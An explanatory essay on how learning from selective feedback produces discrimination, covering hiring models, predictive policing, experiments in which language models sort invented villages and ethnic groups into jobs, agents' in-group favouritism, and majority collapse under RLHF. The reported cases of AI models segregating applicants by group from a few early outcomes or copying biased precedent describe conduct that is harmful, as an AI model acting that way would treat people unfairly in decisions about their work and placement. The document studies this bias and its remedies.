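The players in these games learn alone, whereas the firms in Komiyama and Noda's *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) can all see the records of earlier hires. The paper models a labour market where many firms make one hire each. Applicants have visible characteristics, such as exam results, and a skill that shows only on the job. The firms have no prejudice and hire whoever has the highest predicted skill. They predict skill with a separate formula for each group, since a recommendation letter, for example, may mean different things in different cultures. The same formula actually fits both groups, but the firms don't know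 this.

If the first few minority workers happen to do badly, the formula for their group will give predictions that are too low. Whether the firms correct this error depends on how many applicants each group has. When each vacancy has one applicant from each group, the majority applicant is sometimes weak enough for the minority applicant to get the job despite the low prediction. These hires give the firms new data, and the error fades. Komiyama and Noda proved that the total loss in this case grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero.

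When many majority applicants compete with a single minority applicant, at least one of them nearly always looks good. The firms may then never hire from the minority again, which Komiyama and Noda call "perpetual underestimation". In their simplest case, slightly more than log₂ N majority applicants per vacancy are enough, where N is the number of hires, or about ten for 1,000 hires and 20 for a million. The probability of perpetual underestimation then hardly falls as N grows, and the expected loss rises almost in proportion to N.

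No firm in this model repeats its own choice. A firm that has never hired before inherits the lopsided record, much like the participants who watched somebody else's game. Unlike in the hiring game, the error also hurts the firms, because their applicants differ as individuals and a firm that passes over a whole group sometimes passes over the best person. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey, discusses the model alongside one by Che, Kim and Zhong about markets that run on ratings and recommendations. In that model, society can also get stuck knowing little about a disfavoured group, which they call a "learning trap".

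This particular error could not arise if the firms pooled their data instead of using separate formulas, because they would then judge minority applicants by everybody's record. But pooling would cause other errors wherever the same letter or exam result means different things for different groups.

### Interviews at a large company

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, looked for the effect in real applications to a Fortune 500 company, for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared the recruiters' interview choices with those of two algorithms. Both predicted whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer, and learned from new results. One chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance. The other used an upper-confidence method, which favours applicants whose prospects are less certain.

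| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm that only exploits | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm that also explores | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploiting algorithm was much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but it cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. The exploring algorithm more than doubled that share, although nobody had given it a diversity goal. Li and colleagues conclude that there need not be a trade-off between diversity and quality, which is fair as a comparison with the recruiters. However, the exploring algorithm's hiring success was about five percentage points lower than the exploiting algorithm's. This gap may narrow over time, since they also found that exploring algorithms learned more effectively about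 simulated changes in applicants' prospects.

Selective feedback also limits the researchers, because the company knows the outcome only for people it interviewed. They estimated outcomes for the other applicants from similar applicants who were interviewed. They also used the random assignment of applications to stricter or more lenient screeners as a check, which supported the same conclusions. A harder problem is that "hired" records the company's own later judgement. If its interviewers underrate some groups, an algorithm that predicts their decisions will learn to do the same. Job performance ratings were available for only a small subset of the people hired.

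### Patrols that find what they look for

When police go where crime-forecasting software sends them, the incidents they find become data for the next forecast. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day they draw a ball to decide which district the only officer visits, then put it back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

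Suppose the districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. In the long run, the red district's share of the patrols is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0% to 100%. The mathematics is the same as for Thompson sampling with two options that always succeed. If the rates differ at all, the share of the district with more crime tends towards 100%. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, patrols in proportion to crime would give that district 52%.

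Reaching that limit can take a very long time. If the districts start level and no record ever expires, a rough calculation suggests that the busier district's record would have to grow to about 30 billion times its original size before that district received nine in ten patrols. Over any realistic period, early luck and old records would matter more than the small difference in crime. Patrols concentrate much faster when old records drop out, as they do in real software that uses only recent data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, over 1,000 days, and each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The model came to send essentially all patrols to one district, although estimated drug use there justified 56.7% of them.

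The adviser compares success rates, and is wrong about groups with little data. The urn instead compares totals, and a district's total rises with every visit that finds something. The software can correct for this by discarding a larger share of the incidents police discover in the district they visit more. If they spend 90% of their days in one district, it should discard 90% of the incidents they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other. With this change, the simulated shares settled around the right values. Reports from residents, which come in regardless of where the police are, reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

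The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it may fail if they search harder in some districts than in others. It also requires officers to visit every district at least occasionally, because reweighting can't make up for records that don't exist.

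## Language models in the repeated hiring experiment

A language model playing the hiring game has a page of instructions and a growing transcript of its own hires and their results, and it chooses the next applicant by continuing that text. It has no urn of balls or list of estimated success rates. Nobody can tell from this setup alone whether the model will explore like Thompson sampling or settle like the greedy adviser, so Wu and colleagues ran the game many times to find out.

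### The game as the models received it

The instructions make the model a hiring consultant in Toma City, a town of about 100,000 people who come from four ancestral villages. The instructions also list 20 jobs on four lines of five. Lawyers share a line with bankers, doctors with teachers, childcare aides with waiters, and janitors with cashiers.

Each run has the usual 40 rounds and 90% success rate, and the model starts with no memory of earlier runs. Wu and colleagues ran each condition 30 times. They used both direct prompting, where the model gives only a name, and chain-of-thought prompting, where it writes out its reasoning first.

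Two details of the wording could encourage sorting in both models and people. The model is told only which village an applicant comes from, and the instructions include the sentence "Just as in real life, jobs may require different kinds of skills." A reader could reasonably suspect from this that the villages differ in their skills. The four lines of jobs are also the four classes that the researchers later use to measure sorting, so a model doesn't have to infer that a custodian's job resembles a dishwasher's. Wu and colleagues took their materials from the earlier studies with people, so neither detail obviously explains why models and people behave differently.

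### Measuring the sorting

The stratification index (SI) starts from the shares of a group's hires that fall into each class of job. If those shares are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄).

It is 2 bits when the four shares are equal and 0 when one class has all the hires. The index subtracts the groups' average entropy from that maximum, and then averages over runs:

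SI = 2 − (average of H over the groups).

| One group's ten hires across the four classes | Entropy | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 0.47 | 1.53 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| 5, 2, 2, 1 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1.97 | 0.03 |

Wu and colleagues prove that when the four classes have equally many vacancies, the index equals the mutual information between group and class of job, which is the number of bits you learn about someone's class of job from knowing their group. Identifying one class out of four takes two bits, or two yes-or-no questions, so an SI of 2 means that knowing someone's group is enough to identify their class of job.

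An adviser who hires at random still scores about 0.25, because each group gets only about ten hires, and ten random hires rarely divide evenly among four classes. On average, the entropy of a random sample of n hires over k classes is lower than the true value by roughly (k − 1)/(2n ln 2), which is 0.22 for k = 4 and n = 10. The rest comes from smaller corrections and from some groups getting fewer than ten hires. The baseline for scores in a 40-round game is therefore 0.25 rather than zero.

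### How sharply the models sorted

The 200 people in the human baseline averaged 0.84. The leading models averaged 1.39, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 1.79 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at 1.83. In terms of the table, a typical group in a human player's city has a 7, 2, 1, 0 pattern, while a typical group under a leading model falls between 9, 1 and 8, 2. o3's score is what you would get if about two in every three groups had all their hires in a single class and the third had one hire outside its main class.

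The January 2026 version of the study covers 16 models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, and within most families the newer or larger models sorted more. Coverage of the conference version in July suggests the main result held. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) counts 15 models and lists o3 as the most extreme. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* puts the models 65% above people, which matches the figures of 1.39 for models and 0.84 for people, and names GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models at the time.

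### Learned in the game, or brought to it

Wu and colleagues used a second index, the group assignment stochasticity index (GASI), to check whether each group kept ending up in the same jobs across runs. GASI is the distance between a group's distributions over the four classes in two different runs, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), averaged over groups and pairs of runs. A model that produced the same distributions in every run would score 0. A model that sorted groups perfectly into classes but reassigned the classes at random in each run would score 0.75, because a group would be in the same class in only a quarter of all pairs of runs.

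For most models, the jobs a group ended up with varied from run to run. Claude Sonnet 4 under direct prompting is an exception, with a GASI of only 0.30. If its cities were perfectly sorted, that score would mean a group landed in the same class in about 70% of pairs of runs, compared with 25% by chance. Much of the sorting therefore seems to come from a tendency the model already had at the start of each run.

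The instructions always list the villages in one order and the four lines of jobs in one order, so a model could be pairing them by position rather than acting on an opinion about the names. Shuffling both lists between runs would show whether it is.

The single-vacancy check supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues compared its pooled scores with 0.25, the chance level for a full game, although chance gives only about 0.02 over 400 choices. Chain-of-thought scores were close to that lower figure, at 0.03 to 0.08, but four of the five models scored between 0.10 and 0.23 under direct prompting. These small leanings are far too weak to produce an index of 1.39 on their own. However, because the game amplifies early luck, a slight leaning in the first few hires could help determine which hiring pattern the model settles into.

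Wu and colleagues also ran a version with two models in which White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants replaced the villages. They replaced the original jobs with four sets of jobs, such as medicine, domestic work and software, that research on occupational stereotypes links to those groups.

| Model and prompting | SI | GASI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 1.52 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 1.21 | 0.28 |
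| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, chain of thought | 1.29 | 0.30 |

The sorting is about as strong as with invented groups, but the low GASI shows that it is largely the same from run to run. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the models reproducing stereotypes from their training data. An employer couldn't tell the two kinds of bias apart from one final allocation, but could by running the process several times and comparing the results.

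### Changes that made little difference

Having the models write out their reasoning did not generally prevent sorting at the 90% success rate. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, had little effect either. Wu and colleagues also connected two models to ReAct, a common framework in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling software tools. GPT-4o then scored 1.11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.42, so acting as an agent did not remove the sorting.

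The setting didn't matter much. In one variant, the model places refugees in cities across four regions for the Canadian immigration ministry. The refugees come from the Taz, Udi, Ket and Tofa, real peoples of Siberia and the Caucasus, each with fewer than 8,000 members. Wu and colleagues chose them because a model is unlikely to have absorbed stereotypes about such small groups. In another variant, a conscription officer sends members of four clans to training camps known only by numbers such as 417.

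These variants also remove the points and the bonus. The model is told only whether a conscript adapted well. Sorting stayed at similarly high levels, so the game-like scoring did not cause it. The aim was still to place people successfully, however, and a report of success works as a reward here. An objective stated in ordinary language can therefore have the same effect as one stated in points.

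All of these variants, like the original experiment, give the model immediate and clear feedback. A real employer may wait months to learn whether a hire worked out, and may never get a clear answer, so the variants don't show how fast a model would sort people when feedback is delayed and incomplete.

### Lower success rates and richer information

Reducing everyone's success rate to 0.1 helped, but unevenly. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 with chain of thought. Only GPT-4o answering directly and Claude Sonnet 4 with chain of thought scored below the level of random hiring.

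A city where 90% of hires fail is unrealistic, so Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what percentage of people could succeed in each job and used its answers as the true success rates. These ranged from 6% for the class of jobs that includes doctors to 87% for the class that includes janitors. GPT-4o's index rose again, to 0.82 with direct answers and 0.60 with reasoning. By the greedy arithmetic, most of this sorting should happen in the easy jobs, where the first hire usually succeeds and the adviser has no reason to look further. Breaking the results down by job class would test this.

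The other partial remedy was to tell the model more about each person. In the refugee game, Wu and colleagues added an age band, a level of education or both. For comparison, they added hair colour and tattoo shape, which should have little to do with settling into a city.

| Information added | Possible values | Average fall in SI |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 0.43 |
| Hair colour | 4 | 0.25 |
| Education | 3 | 0.59 |
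| Tattoo shape | 3 | 0.44 |
| Age and education | 4 and 3 | 0.70 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 4 and 3 | 0.42 |

They conclude that models respond to how relevant the information seems. The fair comparisons are between features with the same number of values, and the gaps there, 0.18 and 0.15, support this conclusion. However, the tattoo reduced sorting as much as age did.

One explanation is that almost any extra feature lowers the index automatically, because the researchers drew each refugee's features at random. If the model comes to prefer college graduates for Toronto, the graduate on the list may be a Taz in one round and an Udi in the next, and placements by ethnic group will start to look random. The model may then have replaced a false belief about Kets with one about people who left school early, because schooling apparently made no difference to success in this game either.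 The index measures only sorting by ethnic group, so it would fall whether the model had become more even-handed or had started sorting people by something else. Education often does matter outside the game, so there the change could be an improvement. Gemini and Claude stayed at about 0.7 even with the extra information.

### How greedy would an adviser have to be?

Wu and colleagues describe language models as great optimisers, but also as exploring too little. We can't use scores from the equal-rates game to distinguish between these descriptions, because every strategy earns 36. The amount of sorting is more informative, since we can work out how much sorting simple strategies would produce.

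With a separate record for each class of job, Thompson sampling would have an average index of about 0.5 over ten vacancies per class if every hire succeeded, and a slightly lower one if some failed. People sort more than that, with an index of 0.84, and the leading models sort far more.

If each class goes permanently to whichever group the adviser happened to try first for it, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 equally likely ways to assign the four classes.

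| Who gets the four classes | Number of ways | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Each group gets one | 24 | 2.00 |
| One group gets two, two groups get one | 144 | 1.50 |
| Two groups get two each | 36 | 1.00 |
| One group gets three, another gets one | 48 | 0.81 |
| One group gets all four | 4 | 0.00 |

The average, weighted by each group's number of hires, is 1.32. The leading models' mean of 1.39 is close to this, so on average they sorted about as much as an adviser who never leaves a winning group.

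Such an adviser is not obviously bad at maximising reward, since ten vacancies in a class leave little time for exploration to increase the total. A model could act this way because it explores badly or because it correctly estimates that exploring would add little reward here.

This strategy doesn't account for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their scores of around 1.8 require cities in which nearly every group has its own class, and chance would produce that arrangement only 9% of the time (24 in 256). These models seem to have spread the groups across the classes, as if they assumed each village had a speciality. In an example from Tech Brew that fits this, a model learned that someone it had hired was a poor doctor, then avoided that group for doctors' posts and gave its members janitors' jobs. One failure as a doctor is evidence of talent for cleaning only if one already assumes that everybody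 is good at something.

A model can produce this city by following a fairly sensible strategy. Whenever a new class of job comes up, it tries a village it hasn't used yet, and after that it repeats whatever worked. It will have tried all four villages within a few rounds, sooner than many greedy advisers would. A high index therefore shows that the model stopped comparing villages within each class of job, not that it ignored some of them.

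### When the groups really differ

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models would detect real differences by setting each group's success rate at 90% for one class of job, 85% for another, 80% for a third and 75% for a fourth. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash played 40 rounds. The researchers then asked them which group was most likely to succeed at each class of job.

| Group that the models named | After 40 rounds | After 80 rounds |
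|---|---|---|
| Best (90%) | 26.3% | 26.2% |
| Second (85%) | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Third (80%) | 21.5% | 24.4% |
| Worst (75%) | 23.3% | 18.9% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that early feedback swayed the models so easily that they could not adapt their exploration, even when they knew they had 80 rounds.

The task is much harder than it looks. To distinguish a 90% success rate from an 85% one by the usual standards, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an adviser needs about

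(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

observations of each group. Forty rounds spread over four groups and four classes provide two or three, and 80 rounds provide five. No strategy could reliably find the best group with so little data, so a score near 26% is not damning in itself.

A more useful comparison is with an adviser who tries every group equally often in every class and then names the one with the most successes, breaking ties at random. This adviser names the best group 31% of the time with two tries per group, 34% with three and 39% with five. The models' results pool 480 answers, so the margin of error is about four percentage points. After 40 rounds, the models score only slightly below what trying the groups equally could have achieved. After 80 rounds, they are about 13 points behind, a gap too large to be chance, so they learned less from the extra rounds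 than they could have.

The models had little reason to find out which group was best, though. They were told to make successful hires, and the researchers asked about the best group only afterwards. An adviser who knew all the rates from the start would make just 0.9 − 0.825 = 0.075 more successful hires per round than one who picked at random, or three more in a 40-round game. A real adviser would gain less, because it has to spend some rounds learning the rates. The 80-round result is good evidence that the models form opinions from small, uneven samples, but weak evidence that they are bad at pursuing the objective they were given.

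### Games in which exploring pays

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the model a simpler choice. Over 50 rounds, it had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two other models, A or B. A answered correctly 60% of the time and B 50%. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had used A and B and how well each had done. Choi and colleagues ran the experiment 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

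All three models tended to use A either almost every time or almost never. They usually settled on one option within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was B. The upper-confidence method (UCB) chose A more often than B in most runs and kept trying B.

Here too, the models could not have been sure which option was better. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 385 questions to each, and a model that used B throughout would give up only five correct answers on average. How early and how completely the models committed is more revealing. With success rates this close to a half, failures are frequent, and each one is a reason to consider trying the other option. The models' behaviour looks much like that of the greedy adviser, which can still get stuck on B because A's first answer is wrong 40% of the time. That wrong answer lowers the estimate for A from 1/2 to 1/3, and B's estimate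 then has a better than even chance of never falling below 1/3.

Choi and colleagues then had groups of models choose whom to consult on more realistic tasks. Asking the models to balance exploration and exploitation often worked worse than choosing a partner at random. Results improved when a separate program, with an uncertainty bonus like UCB's, made the choice. The models in that condition had the same information as the program, so they seem to have lacked a reliable way to use it.

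Models can explore well in some settings. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (2025), which Wu and colleagues cite, Pan, Xie and Wilson tested models on a computer game in which players combine elements such as water and earth to discover new ones. Most models made fewer discoveries than people did, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than the human players. In the hiring game, its successor o3 sorted the villages more sharply than any other model. These findings are compatible because discovering something new is the goal of the elements game but earns nothing extra in the hiring game.

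Wording also seems to affect exploration. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, varied the text labels on otherwise ordinary bandit problems and found that the labels' associations biased which options the models tried. They also found that the models explored substantially more with negative rewards than with equivalent positive ones.

That second result is hard to explain as pure reward maximisation. Suppose the mayor of Toma City gave 0 points for a successful hire and −1 for a failed one, instead of 1 and 0. Every possible game of 40 rounds would score exactly 40 points less, so the ranking of strategies would be unchanged and a true maximiser would hire the same people. If a model explores more under the second scheme, something besides the objective is affecting its choices. Austin and colleagues suggest that models have learned conventions about rewards from their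 training text, so that the sign of a number affects how good it seems. A model that treats "1 point" as full marks may not explore further, however good the other applicants might be.

### Carrying on the pattern in the record

A model could also produce a segregated city without inferring who is good at what. It could repeat the pattern in its past hires, giving janitors' jobs to Rekus because Rekus had been given them before.

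*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) offers evidence that models do something similar. Chen put eight language-model agents into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of separate test decisions. Chen measured favouritism as the points for the agent's own group minus the points for the other group. The experiments covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

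Earlier studies reported that a bare group label makes models favour their own side. In those studies the agent could not keep any points, so it gave up nothing by favouring its side. When Chen let agents keep points for themselves, the label's median effect fell from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2 across the twelve models that had shown it clearly. The history of play then became the main influence, adding 3.5 to 8 points on eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models.

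To test how that history affected the agents, Chen replaced it with invented ones. When the record showed both groups favouring their own members, agents favoured their own group too. When it showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism nearly vanished. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, every model also favoured the other group, by 0.8 to 9 points. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to behaviour they had observed and had no fixed loyalty to their group.

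GPT-6 Astra's even splits seem to have depended on precedent rather than on a principled commitment to fairness. After live play, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but when given an invented record of groups favouring their own, it favoured its own by 5.6 points. It had opened every live game with an even split, so equality was the only norm in those games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 mostly did not favour its own group even when the record showed everyone else doing so. An early choice that sets the precedent for later ones can apparently lock in equal treatment as well as segregation.

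The hiring adviser belongs to none of the villages, so loyalty is not at issue there. But its transcript still contains a record of its own behaviour, patterned by group. Chen tested the effect of such a record by showing agents only their own past allocations. This alone produced 4.5 to 8.2 points of favouritism on thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra hardly responded to its own record and followed other agents' behaviour instead.

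In the hiring game, the adviser's expected reward is the same whichever village it chooses, and Chen's results suggest that models are most open to superficial cues when this is the case. The wording of the instructions could therefore matter more here than in a version where favouring the wrong village reduced the reward. Chen cites a review by Zhou and colleagues which found that 90% of studies of language-model societies break at least one principle of valid design. Chen also cites other work warning that effects in such societies often vanish once researchers add proper controls.

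The hiring experiment has good controls, such as invented names and repeated runs, but it lacks one that would distinguish inference from imitation. A researcher could give the model a scripted record of 20 hires that sorts the villages neatly, and vary only the reported results. A model that learns from results should keep the pattern if most of those hires succeeded and abandon it if most failed, while a model that imitates its own record should keep it either way.

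The game with a 10% success rate comes closest to this test. Sorting fell when most hires failed, so the models were not just repeating their earlier choices. Yet nearly all of them still sorted more than random hiring would, even though repeated failures gave them good reason to try someone else.

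## Picking one best answer when people disagree

More exploration could correct the adviser's beliefs in the hiring game, but many questions have no factual answer to discover. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether guests should take off their shoes at the door, and 60% of people would say yes (answer A) while 40% would say no (answer B). Those who say no aren't mistaken. They may have grown up in a different kind of home or be picturing a different party, since the question doesn't specify whose home it is.

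Suppose also that the developer gives the chatbot 1 point when its answer matches the opinion of a randomly chosen user, and 0 otherwise. If the chatbot answers A with probability q, its expected score is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

Expected agreement rises with q, the probability of answering A, and is highest at q = 1. Always answering A scores 0.60, while answering A 60% of the time, in line with the population, scores 0.52. The chatbot therefore gains eight percentage points of agreement by never answering B.

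Always giving the majority's answer brings only a modest gain over matching the split, whatever the split is. If the majority's share is p, always giving its answer scores p and matching the split scores p² + (1 − p)², a difference of (1 − p)(2p − 1). The gain peaks at 12.5 percentage points, for a 75/25 split. For a 51/49 split it is about one point, though the minority answer is still never given.

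It isn't obvious that matching the split of opinion is fairer than always giving the majority answer. If 60% of people support A and 40% support B, a chatbot that always answers A agrees with every A supporter and no B supporter. A chatbot that matches the split agrees with A supporters 60% of the time and B supporters 40% of the time, so each A supporter loses 40 points of agreement and each B supporter gains 40. Total agreement falls only because A has more supporters, and it is reasonable to doubt that the number of supporters should decide which approach is fairer.

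### A scoring rule that keeps the split

A different scoring rule gives a different best answer. Suppose the developer asks the chatbot for its probability q that a random person would say A, and scores it with the *log loss*, a penalty of −ln q if the person says A and −ln(1 − q) if the person says B. If 60% of people would say A, the expected penalty is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is lowest where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), so the best report is q = 0.6.

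| Probability given to A | Expected agreement (higher is better) | Expected log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.598 | 1.85 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | infinite |

Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if reporting one's true probabilities gives the best expected score. Unlike agreement, log loss is proper. Both columns describe the same people with the same opinions, so whether the output still represents the 40% depends only on the choice of scoring rule.

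Language models first learn by predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in large amounts of text, under log loss. At that stage, the best possible model would reproduce the split among the writers. Real models fall short of this, and Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) showed in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that the shortfall is larger when more continuations are plausible. In their simplified model, a context that k words could equally well follow takes k times as much capacity to store as a context with a single continuation. They also trained small models on artificial text with known word frequencies and found that, among contexts that appeared equally often, the models were less accurate where more words could follow.

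The models gave some probability to words that should never have followed, so their predictions were too spread out. Anyone worried about majorities might expect the opposite error. A limited model may therefore blur a 60/40 split, but this weakness would not turn it into 100/0.

### Training on preferences

After learning from text, most chatbots go through training on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer. The chatbot then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual reward model assumes that people choose A over B with probability

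e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r is the reward. A 60/40 preference then corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the chatbot trained for reward alone, even a tiny gap would make it always answer A.

Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y and π(y) the new one, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

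The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved, and β sets how much that movement costs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. Differentiate with respect to each π(y), while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, and set the result to zero. This gives ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, so

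π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

For the shoe question, exp(0.41) is 1.5, so training multiplies the starting odds of A by 1.5 to the power 1/β.

| Starting share of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

The trained model matches the raters at β = 1 with an even start. A smaller β pushes it towards the majority. The second row shows a different failure, where a model that started out strongly favouring B still gives the majority's answer only 14% of the time at β = 1. Developers could choose a β that corrects the result for one question, but the same β would also apply to every other question.

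### Preference collapse and what came after

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) raised this concern in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They used *preference collapse* to mean the extreme case in which the trained model practically ignores a minority preference. They argued that this could happen even with a perfect reward model, because the formula carries the starting model's imbalance into the trained model.

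They sampled pairs of responses from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model often gave one response in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspected that length was partly responsible, since a response's probability shrinks with every added word. This makes the evidence hard to interpret, because a "yes" can be worded in thousands of ways, and one wording can be far less likely than a short "no" even if the model is more likely to answer "yes" overall.

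Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, so that training maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y). The best solution then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which is a 60/40 split for the shoe question whatever the starting model. With the bonus applied to all responses, OPT-1.3B produced text that hardly read as language, because most possible strings of words are meaningless and the bonus rewards those too. The researchers therefore applied it only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model. Measured as a KL divergence, the gap between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, though both were still far from a match.

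Later work has mostly treated collapse as a general feature of the objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that a model which collapses may have optimised its objective correctly. They give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, if the starting model gives two answers equal probability, the formula would give the preferred answer 98% even when the preference is only 50.1/49.9. When two answers earn exactly the same reward, their odds stay the same as in the starting model for any β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to maximising expected reward, and argues that too little exploration or too weak a penalty does not fully explain it.

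For any positive β, the formula gives every answer a probability above zero, provided the starting model does too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this correctly and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost never appear in practice.

Real models may also narrow more than the formula predicts. If the reward only separates passing answers from failing ones, the ideal solution at a very small β removes the failures and leaves the passing answers in their starting proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network often can't represent this solution and may have to produce either a varied set of answers with occasional failures or a narrow set with none. A small β makes the narrow set score higher.

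Raising β keeps more variety, but how much it reduces success depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared the KL penalty with a method that has the model rehearse the different correct solutions it has already found. At β = 0.3, the penalty produced more variety and slightly more success than rehearsal on a task called PantryPlan. On another task, MathIR, the model solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts with the penalty, against 82% with rehearsal.

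GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead. They raise the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives, by just enough to make all good answers equally likely. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) keeps the reward but adds a term that pulls the model's answers towards a target distribution derived from that reward. Both methods are meant mainly to produce variety among successful solutions, which is different from representing people. Equal shares would turn the 60/40 split on shoes into 50/50, and if an opinion held by 1% of people counted as good, it would be given as often as the majority's.

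### What the reward model has already averaged away

A chatbot that matched its reward model perfectly could still misrepresent people, because the reward model has already merged their preferences into one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when the data omit something that affects the raters' choices, such as their income, standard training ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

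Borda count does not always favour the majority. Suppose the shoe question has a third answer, C, that guests should wear plastic covers. 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it scores 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, which averages 0.7, so B wins even though most people prefer A to B. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won.

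Comparisons also leave out strength of feeling, because they record which answer each person preferred but not by how much. In one example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and most of its customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information causes each of 80 wealthy students 1 unit of annoyance and is worth 20 units to each of 20 poorer ones. The net benefit is 400 − 80 = 320 units, yet an answer that includes the information loses by 80 votes to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no amount of such data could solve this problem in general.

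They proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the data given to the model did not identify which criterion each rater had used. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on only the helpfulness ratings, 77% with only the harmlessness ratings, and 53% with both. More data of the same kind would not necessarily narrow the range, because the range reflects missing context rather than a small sample.

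Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions seven open reward models reflect, using 493 survey questions with answers from 60 demographic groups in the United States. Overall agreement with public opinion depended mainly on the model, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They agreed most with people from the South who had less formal education. Asking the models to take a particular group's perspective did not correct this. The models date from around 2023, so the ranking may well have changed. Still, the result makes it harder to treat a reward model as a neutral count of opinion, since independent errors would not have favoured the same groups each time.

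### How concentrated answers are today

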